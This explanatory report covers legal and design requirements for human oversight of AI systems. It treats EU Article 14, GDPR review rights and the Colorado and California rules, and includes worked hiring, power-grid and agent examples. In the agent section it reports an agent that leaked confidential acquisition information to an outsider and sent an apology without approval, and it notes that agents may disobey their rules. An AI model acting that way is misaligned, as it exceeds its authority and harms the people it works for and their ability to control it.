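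This works well for mistakes in the data but much less well for discrimination. Many changes might have raised the score from 58 to 74, and the employer chooses which one to report. If a man's name would also have added 16 points, the statement about experience would still be true, and the applicant would have no reason to suspect anything else.

To find that out, someone has to change the name and run the application again. The applicant can't do this, but the provider can, and so can an authority if the employer has kept the application and the provider has kept that version of the tool. A single test might prove little, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. The investigator would need to repeat the test across many applications, as Arcuschin and colleagues did.

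## Human oversight as a design requirement

The payroll applicant could contest her score only after the employer had rejected her. Human oversight should catch such a mistake earlier, while the tool is in use. Article 14 makes this oversight a requirement for product design as well as staffing.

Human oversight doesn't require a person to approve every output. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of oversight and penalties, reads Article 14 as requiring that a human be able to override the system, not that one be present. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a taxonomy of the ways people take part in automated decisions, defines an overseer as someone who is prepared to monitor a system and intervene but is not a necessary link in every decision. On this definition, a recruiter who reads each application and picks the interviewees is making decisions, but she also oversees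 the tool she uses only if she is ready to notice a malfunction and able to act on it.

### The five abilities

Article 14(4) lists what the provider must enable overseers to do. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Clause | Ability | What the provider of the applicant-scoring tool might build |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | A chart comparing this week's scores with last month's, and a warning when the tool can't read part of a CV |
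| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | A forced-error exercise |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | A note that the tool can't reliably separate a 69 from a 71 |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A field for the recruiter's own score, and a way to reopen a rejection |
| (e) | Intervene in the system's operation or stop it in a safe state | A button that stops the scoring and passes waiting applications to recruiters |

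Clause (b) is the weakest because it covers only awareness, so a provider could argue that a warning on the login screen is enough. Researchers have run experiments to test whether aware overseers catch more errors.

Clause (d) affects the design more, because it applies "in any particular situation". A recruiter must be able to ignore one applicant's score without switching off the tool for everyone. If the software emailed rejections to low scorers overnight, she would have no chance to do so.

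For clause (c), AESIA recommends plain language and counterfactuals, which show what change in the input would have changed the output. In one of its two running examples, a system proposes amounts of financial aid for families. The officials who grant the aid should see how accurate the system's predictions have been and whether it treats similar families alike. The technicians should see the same information in technical terms.

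The words "as appropriate and proportionate" qualify all five abilities, and Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A provider can therefore choose lighter oversight for a less autonomous tool, but it has to justify that choice itself.

### Measures built in and measures left to the deployer

Article 14 allows the provider to build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Read literally, this lets a provider build in very little and write "recruiters should check all low scores" in the manual. The employer would then pay for the oversight, and the provider's product would look cheaper than a competitor's with better controls.

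Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to competent people with authority. *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an article from VDE, the German electrical engineering association, explains that the deployer must also follow the provider's instructions and suspend use if it has reason to think that the system presents a serious risk even when used as instructed.

Giving overseers real authority takes more than writing it into their job description. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework by researchers from computer science, psychology, law and other fields, separates an overseer's capability from the feasibility of stepping in. Capability includes permission, skill, willingness and an accurate grasp of the situation. Feasibility depends on things like effort, cost and the time available. Article 26 sets no limit on workload. An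 employer could let its recruiters overrule any score but also expect them to process 60 applications an hour. With one minute per application, they would rarely overrule a score.

AESIA wants the deployer to test its overseers after training them, and to take particular care when the system or its data is updated. For example, a recruiter who learned last year that a hiring tool misreads foreign qualifications may still be watching for that error after the provider has fixed it.

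### Two people for a face match

For remote biometric identification, two people must separately confirm each match before the deployer acts on it. AESIA distinguishes identification, which searches a large database for a match, from uses such as unlocking a phone or controlling access to a building.

Suppose a shopping centre compares 20,000 visitors a day with photographs of people it has banned, and the system wrongly matches 20 of them. If each guard mistakenly confirms one false match in ten, a single guard would confirm two a day. If two guards must both confirm a match and their mistakes are independent, they would confirm 0.2 false matches a day, or one every five days. But if the second guard sees the first one's answer and copies it half the time, the figure rises to 1.1 a day. Even guards who work separately make some of the same mistakes, since a close lookalike can fool both.

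The draft standard on human oversight has a clause on mechanisms to keep reviewers independent, and another on technically preventing unreviewed identifications from being released. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), the draft on logging, has a clause on recording who took part in the review. An inspector could use such records to check whether one person had confirmed a match twice.

Police and border work is exempt from the two-person rule only where EU or national law treats the rule as disproportionate, but those are the uses in which a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

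### What the draft standard covers

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard for Article 14, prEN 18229-3, opened for comment in Germany on 7 August 2026, with a deadline of 7 October. If the European enquiry closed at about the same time and the draft then progressed as quickly as EN 18286, the Commission could cite it in late June 2027, about five months before the requirements apply to recruitment tools. DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) lists a parallel international draft, ISO/IEC 42105, which offers guidance but has no special status under the Act.

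In the standard, CEN-CENELEC mainly advises organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, not employers that buy them. DIN sells the draft from €105.20 and publishes the table of contents for free. The headings show what a provider will have to think about, but not how strict the requirements are.

The main chapter starts with risk scenarios, followed by a clause on the "reaction timeframe". The phrase presumably refers to how long a person has to act before the harm occurs. Further clauses cover the choice and documentation of measures, cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, "overload and conflict", and the review of oversight assignments. CEN-CENELEC then divides the measures into three categories:

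- Retrospective review, in which someone examines what the system has already done.
- Alert-triggered intervention, in which someone steps in when the system or a monitoring tool signals a problem.
- Continuous monitoring, in which someone watches the system as it runs.

The glosses give the ordinary meaning of the headings. On the same reading, the draft's four intervention functions correspond to clauses (d) and (e) of Article 14(4). A recruiter disregards a score by deciding without it, overrides it by substituting her own, and reverses it by undoing what has already happened because of it. The fourth function moves the system to a safe state.

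Two headings suggest that the draft may be stricter than the Act. Article 14 of the Act mentions only awareness of automation bias, but the draft has separate clauses on awareness and on testing, though a test without a pass mark would still be a process requirement. The draft also has a clause on "limitations on residual risk" for measures left to the deployer, which might stop a provider from addressing every problem with an instruction in the manual.

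### Who watches what

A clause-by-clause list of the abilities needed for oversight doesn't specify who should have them. Gaube and colleagues propose three layers of oversight. People in the real-time layer watch individual outputs and can correct them before they cause harm. Those in the systemic layer look for patterns across many outputs and can retrain or redesign the system, or change how people use it. In the third layer, compliance staff check the system against legal and contractual duties. Overseers in every layer monitor, assess the risk, decide what to do, and then intervene or pass the problem to another layer.

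The researchers applied this to a system that scores recorded job interviews. The system transcribes each answer before evaluating it, so poor sound or an unfamiliar accent can lower an applicant's score. A hiring manager gets a warning when the audio is bad or the transcript has too many errors, and can assess that applicant without the score. A technician watches a dashboard for differences between groups and can stop the system. A compliance officer judges whether reported problems amount to unfairness and can also stop the system.

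Filling in the template exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave a problem to the other, but it didn't produce clear decision rules. In the hiring example, the space for those rules contains only an instruction that everyone use their training and discretion. The technician gets a warning when a figure goes out of bounds, but nobody has written down what the bounds are or which breach should stop the system.

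AESIA describes human oversight in terms of levels of autonomy. People must always remain in command, which means they hold ultimate responsibility and make the critical decisions. The deployer then chooses between a human "in the loop", who intervenes in every action, and a human "on the loop", who can reverse actions afterwards. AESIA generally recommends a human in the loop for high-risk systems, even when they handle many cases, because some effects on fundamental rights are hard to undo. In its example of a smart insulin pump, a doctor validates or adjusts each dose before the patient receives it.

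Having a doctor approve each dose works if there are only a few a day. A pump that adjusted its dose every five minutes would produce 288 decisions a day for each patient, and no doctor could consider them all. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* argues that a well-prepared person on the loop may protect people better than someone who is merely present in the loop. The disagreement is partly about terms, because the paper's on-the-loop overseer can intervene while the system runs, whereas AESIA's acts afterwards. But the paper is right that requiring approval for every action doesn't guarantee that anyone thinks about the action.

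### Designing oversight for the applicant-scoring tool

Recruiters usually have days to correct a score, so all three categories of measure are available, but they can't see the earlier steps. In the recruitment pipeline that Punzi and colleagues describe, software extracts information from the CV, converts it into numbers, scores it and produces a shortlist. People make the final decision at the fifth stage. If the software missed a job while reading a CV, recruiters can't tell from the score alone. The provider should therefore display the extracted work history beside the original CV.

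An alert can direct recruiters' attention to likely errors. If the tool gives 200 of the 10,000 applicants a badly wrong score, an alert that flags 80% of these and 4% of the correct scores will go off 552 times a year, including 392 false alarms. Checking every alert for ten minutes would take 92 hours. A more sensitive alert would find more errors, but about 70% of alerts are already false alarms, and recruiters might start dismissing them without checking.

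The other 40 wrong scores raise no alert. To look for them, a recruiter could reread 50 randomly chosen rejections a month without seeing the scores. If all 40 applicants were among the 8,000 rejected, this would find about three of them a year. The check would help few of the wrongly rejected applicants, but three errors with the same cause would justify a search for others.

Human oversight needs a separate rule for when reviewers have more applications than they can read. If four recruiters can each spend 30 hours a week reading applications, they have 120 hours in total. If 3,000 applications arrive in one week and each takes three minutes to read, they need 150 hours. The tool could make up the shortfall by rejecting the 600 lowest-scoring applications unread. A better design would send no rejection until a recruiter had made a decision, so that a staff shortage would cause a delay that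 managers would notice.

Reopening an application achieves nothing once the employer has filled the job, so the employer should finish its checks while interview places remain. Stopping the tool is safe only if someone can take over its work. AESIA pairs immediate deactivation with a business continuity plan. Without such a plan, a recruiter who suspects a fault has to choose between using scores she doesn't trust and having none, and she may well keep the tool running. AESIA also wants the log to record both the action the system proposed and the one the person finally took.

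### Designing oversight for a system that acts in milliseconds

In a contrasting hypothetical case, an electricity company uses AI to predict when an overloaded line is about to fail. The system then cuts the supply to one district within 50 milliseconds to prevent a wider blackout. It is high-risk because Annex III covers safety components in electricity supply. People take about 200 milliseconds to press a button when a light flashes, and much longer to judge whether a line is overloaded, so nobody can disregard or override an individual cut in time.

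The engineers therefore have to decide some things in advance. They could forbid the system to cut the hospital's power, limit it to two districts at once, and require an operator's approval for any cut longer than 30 minutes. After each cut, an alert would go to the control room, where an operator would decide whether to restore power. Engineers would replay the event within a day, and after two wrong cuts in a week they would switch the system off and investigate.

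This oversight can't prevent the first mistake, but it can reduce the harm. Suppose the system wrongly cuts off 10,000 households six times a year. If each outage lasts an hour, the households lose a total of 60,000 hours of supply a year. If the operator restores power in four minutes, they lose 4,000. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and by that measure the operator is quite effective.

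| | Applicant-scoring tool | Electricity system |
|---|---|---|
| Time to prevent harm | Days | 50 milliseconds |
| Retrospective review | Monthly sample of rejections | Replay of every cut |
| Alert | Unreadable CV or unusual score | Every cut |
| Continuous monitoring | Chart of scores over time | Control room display of the network |
| Disregard or override | For any applicant | Only through limits set in advance |
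| Reverse | Reopen the application while places remain | Reconnect the district |
| Safe state | Recruiters read everything | Conventional safety switches take over |

The safe state can't leave the network unprotected, so the company has to keep its conventional switches working and test that they take over properly. Gaube and colleagues' air traffic case has a similar problem. The AI predicts traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead and recommends flight paths, which controllers can reject. If it is switched off, the aircraft are still in the air while controllers work out their paths by hand.

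### An agent that takes thousands of steps

An AI agent pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as searching files, writing messages and using other software. The employer might, for example, replace the applicant-scoring tool with an agent that finds candidates, writes to them, scores them and books interviews, taking 4,000 actions in a hiring round.

If a recruiter spent ten seconds approving each step, the approvals would take about 11 hours and defeat much of the purpose of using an agent. Checking a sample wouldn't help much. If each step independently has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the agent makes four mistakes per round on average and has less than a 2% chance of making none. If it makes four, a recruiter who checks 200 random steps has about a 19% chance of finding at least one.

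Some harms come from a series of steps that each look reasonable. The agent might give away an interview slot whenever a candidate doesn't reply within a day, which over a year could exclude hundreds of people who work nights or care for relatives. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that the safeguards in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models are better suited to a single harmful action than to an agent that gradually adopts a bad strategy.

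Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that overseers should do more of their work before the agent acts. The person in charge writes what they call a normative agenda, made up of rules, constraints, values and conditions for handing over to a human. The agent works within it. Afterwards the person inspects the logs and the agent's justifications, and revises the agenda for the next round. For the recruitment agent, it might include:

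- Never reject anyone or change the job criteria.
- Treat silence as a scheduling problem, not as a lack of interest.
- Pass any request for a disability adjustment to a recruiter.
- Stop and call a recruiter if more than 10% of invited candidates drop out.

The item about silence gives the agent a reason it can apply to situations nobody foresaw, but only if it interprets the reason properly. The 10% limit is easy to enforce but covers only a problem that someone anticipated. An employer needs both kinds of instruction, and even together they can fail to prevent some harms.

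Baum and colleagues describe four ways this can fail. The employer may leave out an important limit, the software may turn an instruction into something else (such as a 24-hour timer), the agent may disobey, or nobody may read the logs. The employer answers for the missing limit and usually for the unread logs, while the provider answers for the garbled instruction and the disobedience. In their view, the person in charge must answer for harm within her role even if she did everything right. She would owe an explanation but not necessarily deserve blame. This is a moral claim and doesn't settle who would be liable in court.

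One objection is that writing rules beforehand isn't oversight, since Article 14 requires people to be able to oversee systems "during the period in which they are in use". Baum and colleagues reply that giving the agent its task, letting it act and inspecting the result are all part of its use, and that the handover conditions bring a person in while it runs. This reply is persuasive, but rules alone would not satisfy clause (e), which requires overseers to be able to intervene or stop the system. The employer still needs someone who can interrupt the agent and knows what it has left unfinished.

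Inspection is also weaker than it sounds, because the agent's justifications may be as incomplete as other explanations from language models. The inspector would do better to start with the record of actions and totals, such as how many candidates lost a slot and after how long.

The employer can still require a person to approve irreversible steps. *Regulating AI Agents* describes a startup's agent that in 2025 told an outsider confidential information about a possible acquisition, then sent an apology without approval. A stop button would not have retrieved the information. If 150 of the recruitment agent's 4,000 steps send a message outside the company, a recruiter can read all 150 messages in 75 minutes, at 30 seconds each. She would catch an improper promise about pay, but she might not notice that the agent had stopped writing to a suitable candidate.

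Groups of agents are even harder to oversee, because harm can come from how they interact. Gaube and colleagues think real-time oversight of such groups may be infeasible and suggest setting guardrails before deployment. Baum and colleagues discuss only single agents. They argue that if nobody can write an agent's agenda as reasons, inspect its behaviour and make corrections take effect, the deployer should wait until someone can. They leave open whether using the agent anyway would breach Article 14, because that depends on each system's risks, autonomy and context.

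## Human review of individual decisions

In human review, a person reconsiders one decision about one individual, often at that individual's request. If a tool that scores job applicants overlooks jobs listed on some CVs, a reviewer who reopens one application can correct that applicant's result but may never learn how many others the fault has affected. An overseer who notices the fault can stop the tool being used on anyone.

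The AI Act requires human oversight, but it gives a rejected applicant a right only to an explanation, not to a review. Any right to a review comes from data protection law or from newer laws on automated decisions. Most of these laws don't apply if a person plays a real part in the decision. When they do apply, the individual can usually ask for a person to review it. An employer could abuse both the exemption and the review by having someone click "confirm" without reading anything, so the protection these laws offer depends largely on what counts as "meaningful" involvement.

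### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. A firm can still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When the firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

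If "solely" is read literally, an employer could escape the rule by adding a recruiter who approves every rejection. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines they finalised in 2018. In their view, token human involvement doesn't count. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the Court of Justice extended Article 22 to firms that only produce scores. SCHUFA, a credit agency, had given a lender a score predicting whether a woman would repay, and the lender refused her a loan. When she asked SCHUFA for information about her data, it told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that its customers made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse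 a consumer loan in almost every case.

The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise nobody would have had to explain the refusal properly, because SCHUFA could have said that it had made no decision, and the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

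A recruitment software company usually differs from SCHUFA because it processes applicants' data on the employer's behalf, and the employer normally remains responsible under the GDPR. The ruling still matters in hiring because the Court considered how much the lender relied on the score, not just who formally made the decision.

The Court didn't say how much reliance is "strong". In the earlier example, recruiters' decisions matched the tool's scores for 9,800 of 10,000 applicants. That could result from heavy reliance on the tool, or from careful recruiters working with an accurate one. A better test would be to show recruiters the same application with different scores and see whether their decisions change.

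### The UK and California tests

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it requires firms to consider, among other things, how far they reached the decision through profiling. It also lets a minister specify cases that do or don't count as meaningful involvement. In earlier guidance, the UK's data protection regulator expected reviewers to weigh the system's recommendation and consider all the input data as well as other factors.

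Under the Act, a UK employer also no longer needs one of the three grounds in Article 22 to automate a significant decision, unless the decision involves sensitive data, such as health data. But the employer must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act applies the word "meaningful" to human involvement in the original decision but not to later intervention.

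California's rules take effect on 1 January 2027 and are more specific. They cover technology that a business uses to make a significant decision without human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan lists the three conditions for human involvement: the reviewer must understand what the output means and how to apply it, consider it alongside other relevant information, and be free to reach a different decision as a result. The rules do not apply to a tool whose users meet all three conditions, or to businesses below certain size thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million.

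Colorado's 2026 law defines "meaningful human review" in more detail than any of these.

| Law | What the person must know | What they must look at | What they must be able to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, under the 2018 guidelines | Enough to be competent to change the decision | All relevant data | The decision |
| UK Act of 2025 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| California's rules | How to interpret and use the output | The output and any other relevant information | The decision |
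| Colorado's 2026 law | The output's intended use, main limitations, types of input and principal factors | Relevant, available primary evidence | The decision, by approving, modifying or overriding it |

The Colorado definition covers review after a decision, while the other tests cover human involvement in making it. The Colorado General Assembly's text also requires that the reviewer be trained and not "default to the system output".

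"Primary evidence" may be the most useful phrase in any of these tests. The rejected payroll applicant had four years of experience, but the software missed one of her jobs and counted only two years. A reviewer who looked only at the work history the software had extracted would confirm the rejection, even if they were well trained, understood the tool and had full authority. A reviewer who opened the CV itself would have a good chance of finding the other job.

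### Colorado's 2024 law and its repeal

In May 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a comprehensive law on AI, *Senate Bill 24-205*. It covered decisions with a "material legal or similarly significant effect" on people's access to jobs, loans, housing and several other things, or on their cost or terms. Developers and deployers of high-risk systems had to use reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination. An employer with the applicant-scoring tool would generally have needed a risk management programme and a yearly impact assessment, and would have had to report any discrimination it discovered to the attorney general. A rejected applicant could have appealed, and a person would have reviewed the decision where technically feasible.

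Governor Jared Polis signed the law but warned that it created a "complex compliance regime", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Industry strongly opposed the law. In August 2025 the state postponed the start date from February to June 2026. A working group of industry experts, business representatives and consumer advocates proposed a replacement in March 2026, according to another law firm, Davis Polk (2026). In April the AI company xAI sued to block the 2024 law, and the US Justice Department joined the case.

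Legislators then introduced the replacement, SB26-189, on 1 May, and the governor signed it on 14 May, about seven weeks before the old law would have taken effect. The Senate approved the final text by 34 votes to 1 and the House passed the bill by 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

The new law drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments. From 1 January 2027, an employer whose tool materially influences hiring decisions must:

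- notify applicants that it uses the tool, which it can do with a prominent public notice
- explain a rejection, and the tool's role in it, within 30 days
- tell rejected applicants who ask how to get factual errors in their data corrected
- offer them human review and reconsideration, "to the extent commercially reasonable"

Developers must give employers documentation that includes instructions for human review. Both must keep records for at least three years, which should help a reviewer more than the EU's six-month minimum for logs. The new law is narrower in some respects, but Davis Polk points out that a decision now only has to "relate to" someone's access to a job or other covered opportunity, with no test of how significant the effect is.

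Supporters mainly wanted to make compliance cheaper and simpler. They had a point about the duty of reasonable care. The 2024 law set no numerical limit on differences between groups, so a firm could complete every assessment and still not be sure it had done enough. Bloomberg Law's *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates* (2026) describes the new law as part of a shift among states from auditing AI tools for bias to telling people about them.

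The privacy group EPIC criticised the loss of what it called important safety and testing requirements. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), EPIC also objected that the law exempts many industries likely to use these tools and doesn't let individuals sue. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Until 2030, a firm usually gets 60 days to correct a violation before enforcement if the attorney general thinks it can be corrected.

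The critics' best argument is that individual review can't replace a search for discrimination. The payroll applicant can show that the tool missed one of her jobs, but not that it gives women lower scores, because her reviewer looks at one file and the pattern appears only across thousands. The 2024 law would have required the employer to look for that pattern before anyone complained. SB26-189 doesn't require the developer or the employer to look for it, though discrimination is still illegal under other laws. SB26-189 does allow courts to divide the fault between the two firms, and it voids contract terms that would shift one firm's liability for discrimination to the other.

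### Colorado's rules on who reviews and how

The statute left the details to the attorney general. Draft rules of August 2026 went well beyond the statute on human review, according to Byte Back (2026). The reviewer would have to be independent of the original decision-maker whenever feasible, understand the subject well enough for the consequences at stake, and be trained to make accurate and objective decisions. The employer would have to protect the reviewer from pressure by managers, and the reviewer couldn't use automated decision-making technology in the review.

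That ban rules out automation that could speed up the work, but it makes sense in the payroll case. A reviewer who asked the same software to summarise the CV would probably get a summary that left out the same job.

The draft also lists factors for deciding whether a review is commercially reasonable, such as the size and reversibility of the harm, the firm's capacity and the availability of qualified reviewers. It presumes that a review is reasonable after a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, such as housing. A lost job interview probably doesn't qualify, so the applicant's case for a review would depend on the other factors.

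If 5% of the 8,000 applicants rejected each year asked for a review, and each review took 15 minutes, the employer would need 100 hours a year. That is a fifth of the 500 hours recruiters need to read every application once, so a large employer would find it hard to argue that the extra work is unreasonable. A small employer with a single recruiter might have a better case, and might also have nobody independent to do the reviews.

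The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require an employer that rejected an applicant because of incomplete information to say what was missing. But the employer wouldn't have to accept the missing information until the applicant asked for human review. The draft would also require the employer to give the principal reasons for a rejection, a requirement that was in the 2024 law but isn't in the text of the 2026 law.

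Businesses thought the rules went too far. Crenshaw argued on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the statute requires only a trained reviewer with the authority to override the decision. This reading leaves out half of the definition, including the duties to consider primary evidence and not to default to the output. At the public hearing on 26 October, business groups also complained about conflicts with existing laws and the short time to prepare, as Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports. EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules.

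The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a recruitment newsletter, reports that the rules were still not final in early December. Under the adopted text, an employer must confirm a request for review within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and AI "may not assist" in the review.

### When a recruiter's review takes the tool outside the law

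The review rules apply only if the tool materially influenced the decision. The August proposal offered two definitions of material influence. By October the attorney general had chosen the one more favourable to businesses, which counts an output only if it was a substantial factor in the decision.

The October draft still presumed influence when the recruiter had seen the score and the decision was consistent with it. Crenshaw objected that this confuses correlation with causation, because a recruiter can reach the same conclusion as the tool independently. The objection is sound on that point, but the adopted text, as Staney quotes it, presumes influence whenever the employer reviews a score about a person before or during the decision, without requiring that the two agree. This seems to answer the objection by broadening the presumption, which the Chamber can't have wanted.

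If recruiters see every score, the presumption now covers all 10,000 decisions instead of 9,800. In practice this probably changes little, because the additional 200 decisions went against the score, and under the rules that counts as evidence that the score didn't have a material influence.

For the remaining decisions, the employer needs evidence about the person who made them. Staney lists evidence that the person independently reviewed substantial information other than the score, had the authority and the time reasonably necessary to do so, and had subject expertise. The rules give the example of a hiring manager who sees each candidate's AI score but also reads their work samples and interviews them. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else can't rebut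 it.

None of the tests in the table covers the time a reviewer spends on each case, so recording it is a valuable addition. An employer that logs how long each file was open will have better evidence of human review than one that keeps only the recruiters' decisions, although an open file doesn't prove that anyone read it.

### One rejected applicant under four laws

The tool missed one of the payroll applicant's jobs, so she scored 58 instead of 74 and did not get an interview. Her rights depend on where she applied and on what the recruiter did. In one version, the recruiter approves a batch of low-score rejections without opening the CVs. In the other, the recruiter sees her score, spends three minutes on her CV and misses the same job.

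| Where she applies | The recruiter opens no CVs | The recruiter reads her CV but misses the job |
|---|---|---|
| EU | She can obtain human intervention and contest the decision; the employer also needs a valid ground for automating it | Probably no right to a review, unless the recruiter relied heavily on the score |
| UK | She can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision | Probably no right to a review |
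| California | The rules apply if the employer is large enough, but she may have no right to a human appeal | The rules probably don't apply |
| Colorado | She gets an explanation and can ask for correction and, if commercially reasonable, a human review | The same, unless the employer proves that the recruiter's review was independent |

California's result in the first version comes from an exception for hiring. The rules normally require a business to let people opt out of automated decisions or appeal to a person who can overturn them. Zweifel-Keegan explains that the business doesn't have to offer either option if it uses the tool solely to assess ability to perform the job and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. The applicant could argue that a tool that misses jobs doesn't work. The employer would presumably answer that it works for nearly everyone else.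 The applicant would still have a right to learn how the employer used the tool's output.

The second version is harder to defend because the applicant has suffered the same mistake with the same result, but may have no right to a review because a person made the mistake too. These laws treat human involvement in the decision as a substitute for the right to a review, which is reasonable only if that involvement was good enough to catch the tool's errors. Researchers have tested how often people catch them. In Colorado, the presumption at least favors the applicant, and the employer has to produce the evidence.

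Correcting the data may help her more than a review. In the EU and the UK, she can ask the employer to correct inaccurate personal data even if a recruiter made the decision. Colorado's right to correction covers facts but not "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". She could therefore have her work history corrected from two years to four, but the employer wouldn't have to change her score of 58. She would still need the human review to get a new decision.

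She may also get that decision too late. If a Colorado employer explains the rejection on day 30, she asks for a review ten days later, and the employer takes the full 45 days, the review ends on day 85. Someone else may well have the job by then. Colorado's statute requires "reconsideration" but doesn't require the employer to hold an interview place open in the meantime. Under the GDPR, the employer normally has one month from the request and can extend that by two more.

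If an employer ignores an applicant in the EU, she can complain to a data protection authority or go to court, and can claim compensation for any damage. An applicant in Colorado can only ask the attorney general to act, and for now he can't. While the xAI case was pending, he agreed to a court order that also covers any replacement law. As Davis Wright Tremaine quotes it, the order bars him from enforcing the law over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. Staney reports that the order was still in force in early December. As worded, it permanently bars him from acting on those violations. For example, if an employer refused a review in January 2027 and the court ruled in March, he could never act on that refusal.

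## What the evidence says about human overseers

Laws on human oversight and review assume that a person who checks a system's output will notice and correct its errors. The catch rates given so far for the applicant-scoring tool, 70% in a test and 40% in live use, were invented. Researchers have measured real catch rates in several fields, ranging from 12% of errors to more than half.

### Two objections to oversight rules

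*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that people keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

Green's first objection is that people mostly can't do what these policies ask. Even people who are more than token reviewers often use their discretion badly. Police in London judged face-recognition matches correct at three times the actual rate. American judges made the opposite mistake, often overriding recommendations to release defendants before trial. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Training and explicit instructions to check the output reduce automation bias but don't remove it.

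An agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do. The agency then asks the same staff to find the algorithm's mistakes, which is harder than making the predictions.

The second objection is that oversight rules make flawed systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does change sentences, a court should first make sure it is good enough to use.

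Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead. A public agency would have to justify in writing any use of an algorithm in high-stakes decisions before adopting it. Some uses, such as face recognition by police, would be banned. For the rest, the agency would consider how much the decision calls for individual judgement and how trustworthy the algorithm is. It could let a trustworthy algorithm make routine decisions largely alone, but could not use an untrustworthy one in decisions that need judgement. In intermediate cases, people would keep deciding alone unless experiments showed that the algorithm improved their decisions. The agency would also need evidence that people could do the overseers' job, first from lab studies of laypeople and then from studies of practitioners. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan, much as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts,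 has had to approve surveillance technology since 2018.

Most of this evidence concerns older prediction tools, and human oversight of those tools didn't always fail. Green cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The proposal allows for such cases, since it requires only that agencies stop assuming oversight works.

### Recruiters and lenders with a biased tool

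The Commission's JRC ran the experiment closest to the applicant-scoring tool. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people add up as many sums as they could in five minutes and decide how much of a small loan to pay back. They then trained models to predict who did well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

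In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose between two applicants 12 times. Participants' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. A third of them worked alone, a third had a fair model and a third had a generic one. The researchers told the group with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

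The group using the generic model followed it as readily as the others followed the fair model. Professionals who worked alone favoured women, those using the fair model favoured neither men nor women, and those using the generic model favoured men. The fair model did not remove bias by nationality.

Yet even when a model's output clearly favored one applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the model. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias.

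A tool can change the outcome even if people usually ignore it. Suppose recruiters working alone would choose the woman in 52 of 100 evenly matched pairs, and a biased tool lowers that to 47. Only five decisions have changed, but the recruiters now favour men. Each recruiter makes only 12 of these choices, which is too few to notice the shift.

The task was artificial, and real recruiters know more about applicants than six characteristics. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and calls for continuous monitoring of outcomes.

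### Doctors who get wrong advice

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that automation bias causes. People make errors of commission when they follow a system's wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. Medical experiments usually test for errors of commission by planting mistakes in the system's advice.

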